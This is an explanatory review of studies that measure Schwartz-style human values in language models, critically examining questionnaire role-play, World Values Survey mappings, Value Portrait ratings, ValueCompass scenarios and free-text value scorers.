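Rozen and colleagues conclude that models have an "implicit understanding" of how human values relate, because even the anchor mentioned just one value. They suggest that models may have learned this from text or during later training, and that studying models at different stages of training could show which. In the preprint, they state that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. In the published discussion, they leave this out and instead describe the answers to the plain prompt as probable artefacts of the training data.

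The anchored results support "understanding" of the values, but they don't show that models hold them. A psychology student who has learned Schwartz's circle could fill in 300 questionnaires for 300 invented people, and the answers would form the circle whatever the student's own values are. The close fit with names alone doesn't show that models hold the values either, because a model can also use what it has learned about people with a certain title or surname.

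A model might even produce the anchored results without any knowledge of how people's values go together. Phrases and portraits for neighbouring values often use similar language. The anchor for benevolence–caring mentions "helping and caring" for people who are close, and the one for universalism–concern mentions "caring and seeking justice" for everyone. A model that rated each portrait by its similarity to the anchor phrase would therefore also give neighbouring values high scores. Researchers could test this by measuring the similarity of every phrase to every portrait and checking whether the wave remains after controlling for that similarity.

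To test whether a model holds values or only knows how people's values relate to each other, researchers would have to create the differences through training instead of prompts. They could train each of twenty copies of one model on examples of conduct that serves one value, such as strictly following rules, without naming the value or describing a character. Each copy would then answer the questionnaire as itself, with no description of a person in the prompt. If the copy trained to follow rules also rated tradition and security higher and stimulation lower, such a description could not explain the change. If only its ratings for rules rose, the structure in the anchored answers would look more like knowledge that the model uses when it plays a part.

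An easier check would ask a model to predict how a described stranger would answer, then compare those predictions with the answers it gives when asked to respond as that person. If the two sets matched, there would be no reason to treat the role-played answers as more than predictions.

*Teaching Values to Machines*, co-written by Rozen, includes a comparison that helps show how much a prompt's wording contributes to the results. The main experiments described each value in a sentence or two. When the prompts gave only the value's name, the expected conflicts between opposite regions of the circle appeared only in part, so the descriptions accounted for part of the result. The description of tradition, for example, included instructions to be humble and devout as well as respectful of custom.

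### From induced values to reported behaviour

*Teaching Values to Machines* mainly tested whether a model prompted to adopt a value also reports the behaviour that goes with that value in people. Each prompt asked the model to imagine being a person who "greatly values" one of Schwartz's original ten values. Seven models, from the older Flan-T5-XXL to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered the 40-item PVQ and five behaviour questionnaires. The researchers repeated each prompt 100 times at temperature 0.7.

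They then combined the simulated people in different proportions. One mixture weighted the ten prompts equally. Another was based on a human study in which about 53% of people had no single dominant value. It used the model without a value prompt to represent that group, and weighted the ten prompts by how often each value was dominant among the remaining people.

The study scores value structure as 1 minus the misfit between the human and simulated maps, so a perfect match scores 1. The equal mixture scored 0.79 on average, and the mixture with unprompted answers scored 0.83. With the second mixture, individual models ranged from 0.77 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.88 for Llama 3 70B. These scores correspond to misfits of about 0.12 to 0.23, similar to those of Rozen and colleagues' anchored models, although maps of ten and nineteen values aren't strictly comparable.

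To test behaviour, the researchers correlated each value with each behaviour across the simulated people, collected the same correlations from published human studies, and then correlated the two sets. The last column gives the average result for the seven models with the second mixture.

| Questionnaire | What it asks | Human comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them up so that a partner and a charity each get 15 | 46 Israeli business students | .78 |
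| Everyday behaviour | How often the respondent did each of 85 things in the past year | Adults and students in four countries | .73 |
| Big Five | 60 items on personality | 246 Israeli psychology students | .64 |
| Donation causes | How likely the respondent is to give to each of nine kinds of cause | 1,318 donors in Australia and the United States | .45 |
| Prosocialness | How often the respondent helps, shares and comforts | 585 young adults in Italy | .39 |

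Qwen3-235B had the highest average over the five questionnaires (.68), and Llama 3 8B had the lowest (.46). On prosocialness, Llama 3 8B showed no agreement with people (−.04).

These figures describe the pattern of the correlations, not their strength. Suppose power correlates with three behaviours at −.20, .10 and .30 in people and at −.60, .30 and .90 in a simulated population. The agreement would be 1, even though power would predict behaviour three times as strongly in the simulation. A prompt about someone who greatly values one thing may well exaggerate the correlations in this way, since it describes someone simpler than most people.

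The highest figure also has the weakest human benchmark. With 46 students, each human correlation has a standard error of about .15, and the game yields only a few correlations for each value. The significance test doesn't help much, because it ignores the uncertainty in the human data. The researchers drew 100 resamples of the simulated answers and tested whether the average agreement differed from zero, so the result mainly reflects how many resamples they drew.

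None of the five questionnaires records an action. The model gives up no money in the charity game and did none of the 85 everyday things in the past year, but answers for the imagined person. Because the models completed the value and behaviour questionnaires separately, only the shared value prompt links the two sets of answers. The results show that a model can apply one description to several kinds of questions, which is useful for trying out a study before recruiting people. The researchers make no claim about psychological states inside the models.

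A more realistic population didn't clearly help with behaviour either. The mixture that included unprompted answers improved value structure, but the equal mixture agreed slightly better with people on behaviour. The best mixture may therefore depend on the question.

### Inferring a real person's values

*Teaching Values to Machines* also replaced the value prompt with a completed PVQ, from which the model had to infer what kind of person had filled it in. Average agreement with the human value–behaviour correlations fell from .59 to .42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the completed questionnaire than with the prompt (.68 against .66), while Qwen3-235B dropped from .56 to .17. A model can be good at using a stated value but poor at inferring one from evidence, so these seem to be different skills.

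The evidence from real people is less tidy. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with a companion chatbot about everyday matters for about a month. The chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and its instructions did not mention values. A language model then used each person's chat history to answer the PVQ-RR on their behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

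The model gave exactly the same rating as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that answered 5 to every portrait would be within one point whenever the person marked 4, 5 or 6, and people mark most values in that range. For whole values rather than single portraits, the model's scores and the participants' scores had a rank correlation of about .58. Part of that correlation could arise because most people rank the values in a similar order, which a model could reproduce without reading any messages.

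Weighted kappa is a stricter measure because it is zero when agreement is no better than chance, so a program that always answered 5 would score zero.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | .41 |
| Conformity–rules | 57.1% | .12 |
| Power–resources | 49.2% | .11 |
| Face | 50.8% | .07 |
| Self-direction–thought | 74.6% | .01 |

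For self-direction–thought, the model's ratings were usually within one point of participants' own but hardly distinguished one participant from another. Its humility ratings distinguished participants better, although they were within one point less often.

Some errors came from treating an unmentioned subject as unimportant. One participant rated the security of society 5, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. In another case, the model took a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that a participant cared little about wealth. The participants' own answers were also an imperfect standard, since several admitted that they had misread items. When Yun and colleagues showed participants both value profiles without saying which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's.

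A model could describe every participant's values accurately without sharing anyone's. The procedure produced a separate profile for each participant, and the participants disagreed about wealth, rules and tradition, so the model could not hold all their priorities at once. To find out whether it shared one participant's values, researchers would have to compare that person's ratings and choices with the model's own, given without the chat history or an instruction to answer for someone else. The participants made a similar distinction after the study, when 65% agreed that AI systems can understand human values but only 35% agreed that they can have them.

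## Placing models among the respondents of a world survey

Researchers can ask a model the questions from a public survey and compare its answers with those of the real respondents, rather than with those of an invented population. In *ChatGPT cultural values map*, Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models among 107 countries and territories this way. The map's two axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression, and neither comes from Schwartz's theory.

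*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used survey questions to compare 106 models with people on Schwartz's ten values. Of the models, 23 were closed, which companies offer only as a service, and 83 were open, which anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values of their own, that advanced models converge on a narrow and idealised set of them, and that this set lies outside the range of human values.

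### From survey answers to ten values

The human answers come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which had 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Zhang and colleagues used the answers of about 95,000 respondents to 242 of the survey's questions, on religion, politics, the economy and social life.

Each model was asked every question in 625 situations, for a total of 151,250 queries per model. The situations covered every combination of five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625).

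Five language models labelled each question with the Schwartz values it concerns, and a majority vote decided the final labels. Each question has a weight for every value: +1 if it counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it is unrelated. The answers become numbers from 0 to 1.

For example, one question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. "Very important" counts as 1.00, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. All five labelling models assigned this question to stimulation and conformity. If a person answers "rather important", 0.66 therefore goes into that person's averages for stimulation and conformity, and the other eight values get nothing. For a model, the formula weights each possible answer by its probability. A model with a 70% chance of answering "very important" and a 30% chance of "rather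 important" gets this number for both values:

0.70 × 1.00 + 0.30 × 0.66 = 0.898

These labels are hard to defend because a question about friends fits much better under benevolence, the value that concerns people close to the respondent. Stimulation and conformity also lie in opposite regions of the value circle, so a single answer raises the scores of two values that tend to conflict.

Zhang and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but five models can share a mistake, and the researchers report no human check. They also tested four of the five models that did the labelling. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used models to label the morals of stories with Schwartz's values and found that Gemini assigned values at a substantially higher rate, regardless of who wrote the moral. A majority vote limits the effect of one model's habits, but it doesn't correct errors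 that most of the models make.

Even careful labels could be wrong, because several values can lie behind one opinion. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) therefore calls it "hazardous" to infer basic values from opinions. Someone who thinks free speech is the most important goal for society may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Schwartz allows that a large number of questions from many areas of life might reveal people's priorities, and 242 questions is a large number. But he expected researchers to look for patterns in the answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues assigned the labels in advance.

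The questions may also cover the value circle unevenly. Dobewall and Rudnev (2014), in *Common and Unique Features of Schwartz's and Inglehart's Value Theories*, compared Schwartz's theory with that of Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist whose ideas shaped the World Values Survey. They found that Inglehart's questions don't cover two regions of Schwartz's values.

The human results are another reason to doubt the mapping. The mapping ranks universalism first, power second and conformity third for humanity as a whole, but power ranks near the bottom almost everywhere in PVQ data. A different sample could hardly explain such a large difference, so the mapping is the more likely cause.

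The power score may also depend on very few questions. When Zhang and colleagues later tried to change the values of two small models, the score always changed by amounts such as 0.165, 0.335, 0.500 and 0.835. An average of two questions with four answers each would change in these steps.

### How far the models are from people

Zhang and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between each model's ten scores and the human average. The table shows some of the 22 models they report. Spread is how much a model's scores vary, on a scale explained below.

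| Model | Distance from human average | Spread | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 | Universalism |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.138 | 0.095 | Stimulation |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 0.150 | Stimulation |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.920 | 0.192 | Stimulation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | 0.453 | Stimulation |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 | Achievement |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | 0.221 | Universalism |
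| *Closed models, reported average* | 0.984 | 0.159 | |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.146 | 0.064 | Stimulation |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.890 | 0.075 | Achievement |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | 0.181 | Hedonism |
| *Open models, reported average* | 0.752 | 0.110 | |

The twelve closed models that Zhang and colleagues list have an average distance of 0.949, slightly less than the reported figure. They give a human distance of 0.527, so they describe closed models as 87% above the human baseline and open models as 43% above it.

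Nine of the twelve closed models have stimulation as their highest value. Tests that measure Schwartz's values more directly give different results. On Value Compass, a set of benchmarks, models gave low priority to stimulation, hedonism and power. In *Value Portrait*, most of 44 models put benevolence, security and self-direction first, but security isn't among the top three values of any of the 22 models that Zhang and colleagues list. The tests ask different things, but labels like those for the friends question could also produce this result. A model that says friends are very important gets a higher stimulation score even if it shows no interest in excitement.

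The distances may also have little to do with priorities, because the scoring formulas don't centre the answers. Suppose a model has exactly the same priorities as the average person but scores 0.3 points higher on every value. Its distance is

√(10 × 0.3²) = 0.949

which is the average for the twelve closed models. A general habit of agreeing, or of choosing the most approving answer, could therefore account for a distance of this size. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that larger and more heavily aligned models generally score higher on socially desirable dimensions. What Zhang and colleagues call an idealised core may partly be this tendency.

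### Are the models outside the human range?

The human figure of 0.527 is the average distance between people, but the models' figures are distances from the human average. These aren't comparable, because two people who differ from the average in opposite directions are further from each other than either is from the average. For two people chosen at random, the average squared distance between them is twice the average squared distance from the human average. A typical person is therefore about 0.527 / √2 = 0.37 from the human average. Correcting this mistake makes the models look further out, with closed models about 2.6 times as far from the human average as a typical person and open models about twice as far.

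However, a model can be further out than a typical person and still be within the human range. Zhang and colleagues sorted the respondents into five groups with similar scores. The group closest to most closed models, which they call Dynamic Challenger, has high scores for stimulation (0.85), power (0.69) and self-direction (0.65). This group contains 10.5% of the respondents, or about 10,000 people, although they describe it as lying outside the natural range of human values.

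| Group | Share of respondents | Distance from human average | Highest values in the table of results | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0.171 | Power, universalism, conformity | High stimulation and self-direction |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 0.316 | Power, self-direction, universalism | High power, almost no stimulation |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 0.499 | Self-direction, stimulation, universalism | Low on all ten values |
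| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0.322 | Universalism, tradition, conformity | High power and self-direction |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 0.691 | Stimulation, power, self-direction | High stimulation, power and self-direction |

Two of the groups have descriptions that don't match their highest values in the table. The Quiet Conformists may not have distinctive values, since a person who avoids strong answers would also score low on everything.

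Six of the 22 models, including both Claude models, are closer to the human average than the centre of the Dynamic Challenger group, which is 0.691 away. This doesn't prove that these models resemble any real person, because they could differ from the average in a direction that no person does. Researchers could check by measuring how far each model is from its most similar respondent, and how often respondents are that far from their own nearest neighbour.

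Zhang and colleagues also compared whole sets of scores, using the Wasserstein distance. If each group is a pile of sand, this is roughly how far the sand has to move, on average, to turn one pile into the other. A pile may have to move because its centre is in a different place or because it is wider or narrower. For a single value with bell-shaped distributions, the formula is

distance² = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

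If a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a country averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared distance between them is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and 90% of it comes from the difference between averages. The study's formula extends this calculation to ten values.

The largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from their nearest country. This is the best evidence that models differ from human populations, because it compares groups with groups. Differences between averages made up about 91.9% of the squared distance, so this result depends mostly on the models' averages and raises the same doubts about labels and approving answers.

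People and models also answered under different conditions. The survey asked people about their own lives, without first describing an economic crisis or a strict superior. The models' scores come from situations with various levels of pressure, which changed their answers. Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' answers without any situation, and comparing those with the survey would be fairer.

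Showing that models converge requires measuring the distances between them, not just their distances from people. The published figures show that some pairs of models are far apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the human average and Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.608, so they are at least 1.505 − 0.608 = 0.897 from each other. That is much more than the average distance between people, 0.527. By the same calculation, Gemini is more than 0.527 from seven of the other eleven closed models in the table.

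Some models may well be close together, particularly those from the same company. Six of the nine closed models nearest to the Dynamic Challenger group come from OpenAI. A different comparison also found less agreement between companies. *The Economist* gave 25 models the World Values Survey and used the survey's own two axes. According to the investor Tunguz, most models leaned towards self-expression but were surprisingly far apart.

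### Spread within a model and between people

Zhang and colleagues measured the spread in the table above on a two-dimensional map of the ten values, made with UMAP. This technique is designed to keep similar points together, but it can distort the gaps between groups and the size of each group. Small spreads and large gaps on such a map are therefore weak evidence that models have unusually uniform values.

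They also measured variance with all ten values. Eleven of 21 models varied less than the least varied country, so their statement in the text that models vary less than any national group is true of only about half the models.

Even for those models, the comparison is between one model's answers in different situations and the answers of different people. One person's answers in 625 imagined situations might also vary less than the answers of people across a whole country.

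The scoring formula also makes the models look more uniform. If half of a country answers yes to a question and half answers no, people score 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that is equally likely to answer yes or no in every situation gets an average score of 0.5 each time, so its scores have no spread. Researchers could make the comparison fair by drawing one answer at a time from the model instead of averaging over its possible answers.

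The two Claude 4.6 models, the newest in the table, have by far the largest spread, although Zhang and colleagues argue that models become more concentrated with each generation. Closed models, which the researchers describe as the most tightly clustered, also have a larger average spread than open ones.

The researchers also base their case for values on a test separate from the survey. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict the emoji in a tweet five times, and found that the models often repeated the same wrong answer. If a model answers with a heart four times and a flame once, and the correct answer is the flame, its consistency is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.2. The average gap between consistency and accuracy was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers see this as a sign of a stable inner orientation, but a model can also repeat a wrong emoji because it has learned to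 associate certain words with it, so the repeated errors don't show that the model has stable values.

### Pressure, reasoning and tuning

Situational pressure clearly changed the models' answers. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values and position in a hierarchy affected six. Strong pressure tended to lower achievement, hedonism and stimulation. Zhang and colleagues described the size of the change with a curve that flattens as the pressure p rises from 0 to 1:

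change in score = χp − γp²

χ is the initial sensitivity and γ is how quickly it levels off. With χ = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, a pressure of 0.5 changes the score by 0.15 and a pressure of 1 changes it by 0.20, so doubling the pressure increases the change by only a third.

Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models hold self-transcendence values more firmly, but the difference could also come from the number of questions used to measure each value. If power depended on two questions and universalism on 50, moving one answer by one step would change the power score by about 0.17 and the universalism score by less than 0.01. The situations describe a person's circumstances, so a model may be predicting how someone under that pressure would answer. Since no people answered in these situations, the results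 don't show whether models are easier to influence than people.

Step-by-step reasoning had smaller effects. The researchers added the instruction "Let's think step by step" and compared the scores with those from direct answers. On the scale from 0 to 1, hedonism rose by 0.056 on average and achievement by 0.047, while power fell by 0.014. They interpret this as a shift towards self-enhancement and conservation, although power, a central self-enhancement value, moved the other way. Reasoning also made the models less sensitive to the situations. The overall measure fell from 1.58 to 1.39, a drop of 12% rather than the reported 8%. Sensitivity to risk was the exception and rose by 13%.

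Instruction tuning did not consistently move models closer to people or farther from them on the UMAP map. The comparison covered 24 pairs of Qwen and Llama models, with each pair showing one model before and after tuning.

| Change | Pairs that ended nearer the human average |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 11 of 24 |
| Reasoning, tuned models | 19 of 24 |
| Reasoning, untuned models | 16 of 26 |

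In nine of the 18 Qwen pairs, the tuned model ended further from people than the untuned one, although Zhang and colleagues write that tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards people. The smallest Qwen3 model's distance rose from 2.4 to 10.6. The figures better support their more cautious conclusion that heavier tuning doesn't guarantee human-like values. Reasoning brought tuned models nearer to people somewhat more often than it did untuned models, but the difference is small for so few pairs, and the UMAP map may distort it.

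They then used these measurements to recommend the least demanding way to change each value, choosing from a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, further training on examples, or a return to the first stage of training. They tested the recommendations for ten values in each of two models on a different dataset, and 14 of the 20 were correct. But a prompt was enough in 17 cases, so always recommending a prompt would have been more accurate. They also seem to have used a lower threshold for a successful change when testing the recommendations than when making them. A change of 0.240 was too small when they made the recommendations, but 0.215 was large enough when they tested them.

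### Results that don't depend on the labels

Some of the findings hold even if the labels are wrong. A model and a person who gave the same 242 answers would get the same ten scores under any labels, so a large distance shows that a model's answers differ from the average person's, as long as the researchers scored both in the same way. They may not have, because the printed formula for models subtracts answers to questions with a weight of −1, while the formula for people has no minus signs. But the researchers may have reversed people's answers to those questions at an earlier step.

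A small distance is harder to interpret because differences can cancel out. Claude Opus 4.6 could give more importance to friends than people do and less to something else that counts towards stimulation, and its stimulation score would stay the same. The model could differ from people in many such ways and still have a small distance.

Differences between models are better supported, because all the models answered the same questions in the same situations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 clearly gave different answers, and the described situations changed the models' answers. The labels matter once researchers name the values that differ or changed.

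Researchers could avoid the labels by comparing the answers directly, counting for each model the questions on which its average answer lies outside the range of the 66 national averages. They could also test the labels on people, because an earlier wave of the World Values Survey included ten of Schwartz's portraits alongside its other questions. If respondents who rated the power portrait highly didn't also score high on power under the new labels, the labels would be measuring something else.

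## Values read from answers to realistic situations

People ask chatbots to write a message to newlyweds, or what to do about a friend who has started taking drugs. They rarely ask the kind of question the PVQ does, such as how much the chatbot resembles someone who values tradition. A model's high benevolence score on the PVQ matters to these users only if its advice is also kind. Several research groups have therefore looked for values in answers to realistic requests.

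The wording of questionnaire items also often reveals which value they measure, as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* found. When the researchers rewrote the items to make this less obvious, models rated items for the same value less consistently. Realistic requests and answers contain fewer such clues.

### How Value Portrait chose its answers

*Value Portrait* built a test from realistic requests in four steps:

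1. The researchers filtered about 1.1 million texts down to 104 requests. They took 26 each from two collections of chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the American advice column Dear Abby.
2. GPT-4o wrote five short answers to each request, each from a different point of view, which gave 520 answers.
3. The researchers recruited 681 people, who rated on the PVQ's six-point scale how similar the answers were to their own thoughts. About 46 people rated each answer. They also completed the 21-item PVQ.
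4. For each answer and each of the ten values, the researchers correlated people's ratings with their PVQ scores. An answer counts towards a value if the correlation is at least .3 and statistically significant.

For example, one answer advised a student whose friend used drugs to involve a trusted adult. People who liked this answer tended to score high on conformity (.53) and low on self-direction (−.36), which makes sense. Other correlations are surprising. When a user asked what to do about loneliness, one answer suggested getting back in touch with family and old friends. Liking this answer correlated positively with achievement (.49) and power (.37), and negatively with benevolence (−.34).

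The researchers see such results as a reason to trust people's ratings over guesses about what a text expresses. They had first asked GPT-4o to write answers that each reflected a particular value, but only 9 of the 80 answers correlated with the intended value. One answer meant to reflect power recommended joining "influential circles", which sounded forced.

Some of the surprising links may be due to chance, however. With 46 raters, a correlation of at least .3 in either direction appears by chance about 4% of the time. The study tested 520 answers against ten values, or 5,200 correlations, so about 220 would reach that threshold even if no answer were linked to any value. The study found 549, so up to two in five of the links could be false. The test probably misses real links too. The researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3, but by the usual calculation this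 takes about 85 raters, and 46 give only about a 50% chance.

Many answers correlated with more than one value, usually in a way that fits the circle. Values that correlated with an answer in the same direction were 1.6 steps apart on average, compared with 3.5 steps for values that correlated in opposite directions. This is weaker evidence that the answers reflect values than it seems, because people who score high on benevolence also tend to score high on universalism, so an answer that correlates with one by accident will often correlate with the other.

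### What 44 models rated highest

Between February and April 2025, the researchers asked 44 models how similar each answer was to their own thoughts, and centred the scores. Benevolence, security and self-direction ranked high for most models, while tradition, power and achievement ranked low. Benevolence came first for 24 models, and tradition came last for 22. The table shows some of the results.

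| Model | Benevolence | Security | Self-direction | Achievement | Power | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.35 | −0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 | −0.48 | −0.37 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.64 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
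| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.31 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.43 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Larger models generally had more pronounced profiles. In the Qwen2.5 family, the variance between a model's ten scores rose from 0.002 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.249 at 14 billion, though the smallest model, at 0.5 billion, was an exception with 0.113. A flat profile may mean that a small model can't distinguish the answers by the values they express. But a model of any size will also have a flat profile if it gives almost every answer the same rating. This may explain the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose ten scores all lay between −0.03 and +0.07.

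Reasoning models scored higher on benevolence. The researchers suggest that reasoning step by step may strengthen ethical priorities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the clearest evidence, because the researchers tested it with and without reasoning. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker, because o1-mini and o3-mini are different models from the ones they were compared with. The comparison group included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored only 0.10 on benevolence. One version of GPT-4o scored 0.79, higher than o1-mini's 0.72.

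Scores can also differ greatly between versions of the same model. The September 2024 version of Mistral Small scored −0.22 on benevolence, and the January 2025 version scored +0.92.

### Predicting the values of groups

The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o's ratings reflect how values differ between groups of people. They told the model, for example, that it was male or politically left-wing, and had it rate the answers again. They compared the results with PVQ data from 37,498 people in the European Social Survey.

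| Difference between groups | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity, men minus women | +0.02 | +0.51 |
| Tradition, men minus women | −0.11 | +0.58 |
| Hedonism, left minus right | +0.03 | +0.74 |
| Universalism, left minus right | +0.37 | +0.44 |
| Tradition, left minus right | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| Conformity, over 80 minus 20–39 | +0.77 | +0.02 |
| Stimulation, over 80 minus 20–39 | −0.83 | −0.11 |

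The researchers emphasise that GPT-4o exaggerates the differences between men and women and between the political left and right. But it was close on universalism, got the direction of the difference wrong for tradition, and almost entirely missed the differences between young and old. A company that used it to simulate customers of different ages would get answers that were too similar.

Some of the error may come from comparing two tests, since the people answered the PVQ, while GPT-4o rated the benchmark's answers. The researchers could check this with their 681 raters by comparing how men and women, or younger and older people, rated the same answers.

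In another experiment, they told GPT-4o that it valued benevolence. Its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But the benevolence score was already high, so it may have had little room to rise. The instruction to value power raised the power score by 0.55 and lowered the universalism score by 1.10, as the circle predicts.

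### What a correlation in people shows about a model

If people who value conformity tend to like an answer, researchers can predict that another person who likes it will probably value conformity too. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, from the same research group, tested this kind of prediction by working out the links between answers and values from four-fifths of the raters and trying them on the rest. The remaining raters gave higher ratings to answers that matched their own PVQ profiles. The answers as a whole therefore reflect real differences between people, even if some individual links are due to chance.

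The correlations don't show how highly an average person would rate the answers for each value. Suppose people rate the benevolence answers 4.5 on average and the tradition answers 3.0, only because the benevolence answers contain better advice. A model that gave the same ratings would seem to put benevolence far above tradition, even though it rated the answers as the average person does. To show that a model's priorities differ from people's, researchers would need to compare its scores with people's average ratings of the same answers.

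The correlations also don't show that a model rates an answer highly for the same reason people do. A person may rate the advice about the trusted adult highly because she respects authority, while a model may do so because the advice resembles the safety advice it was trained to give. The ratings for each value were highly consistent across models, with Cronbach's alphas from .76 to .96, but response bias can also produce high alphas, as it did in Meyer and colleagues' personality tests.

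The follow-up study also replaced ratings with a measure closer to what models write. For eight open models, the researchers calculated how likely each model was to give each of the benchmark's answers to the request. A value scored high if the answers linked to it were likely. The resulting order of values had an average rank correlation of only .31 with the order from the 40-item PVQ, whereas the 40-item and 21-item forms correlated at .74. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower than on the 40-item form.

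The likelihood of an answer depends on its length and wording as well as the values it expresses. Long answers are usually less likely than short ones, and an unusual phrase makes any answer less likely. The gap remained when the researchers corrected for length, but they could not remove every effect of wording. The low correlation shows that a model's PVQ ratings poorly predict which of these answers it is likely to write, but it doesn't show that the likelihoods measure values better.

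### Asking what an AI assistant should value

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *ValueCompass*, used scenarios instead of user requests. (Their project is separate from the Value Compass benchmarks.) They described four uses of AI:

- a novelist uses a model to help describe characters;
- a school uses facial recognition to monitor how attentive students are;
- a social worker uses an algorithm to help decide what housing aid a family receives;
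- a doctor uses a system that suggests diagnoses and treatments.

For each scenario, 28 people from seven countries rated how far they agreed that AI assistants should align with each of 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey. This differs from asking what matters in their own lives, and many participants considered wealth, ambition and enjoying life irrelevant to AI. Five models also rated the values, each with eight versions of the prompt.

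People agreed with more of the values than DeepSeek R1 did. Both supported being capable and successful, but they disagreed about national security and protecting a person's public image. Shen and colleagues report that people often endorsed national security while the models largely rejected it.

The models may have rejected national security because they answered a different question. In their sample prompt, Shen and colleagues ask a model to suppose it is from a certain country and state how strongly it agrees with each value, rather than what AI assistants should do. The scores also aren't centred, so a general tendency to agree could account for some of the differences.

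The overall figures are also easy to misread. Shen and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the best model averaged 0.529 across countries. They coded agreement with a value as 0 and disagreement as 1. With the usual formula, F1 then measures how far people and the model reject the same values:

F1 = 2 × values both reject / (values people reject + values the model rejects)

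People and a model can agree on most values even when F1 is only about 0.5. Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, including 8 of those 10. F1 is 16/30, or 0.53, but they agree on 42 of the 56 values, or 75%: the 8 they both reject and the 34 they both accept.

All five models had their lowest F1 scores with participants from India, ranging from 0.235 to 0.345. Only four people from each country rated each scenario, which is too small a sample to draw conclusions about Indian values.

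### From free text to a value profile

Value Portrait and ValueCompass both ask models for ratings. To measure values in the answers that models write themselves, researchers need a scorer, which is a program or model that assigns values to a text. Value FULCRA (Yao et al., 2024) labels chatbot dialogues with a number for each of Schwartz's values. Generative Psychometrics for Values (Ye et al., 2025) divides a text into short statements, identifies the values each one reveals, and combines the results. Its scorer is a language model called ValueLlama.

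A scorer has to distinguish mentioning a value from supporting it. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a government job to open a shop, and a model answers: "A steady salary matters. Your parents want you to stay. But you have wanted your own shop for years. Hand in your notice." In the table, each statement gets +1 if it supports a value, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if it only mentions it. A dash means the value is irrelevant.

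| Statement | Self-direction | Security | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady salary matters. | – | +1 | – |
| Your parents want you to stay. | – | – | 0 |
| But you have wanted your own shop for years. | +1 | – | – |
| Hand in your notice. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| *Number of mentions* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Total support* | +2 | 0 | −1 |

By mentions, the answer gives all three values equal importance. By support, it clearly favours self-direction. Fischer and colleagues' word counts measured only mentions.

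Even the support scores depend on the scorer's choices. The last statement goes against security and conformity only when read with the earlier ones, so dividing a text into statements can lose information. Security also ends up at zero, although the answer recommends giving it up. A scorer that judged the whole answer might give security −1.

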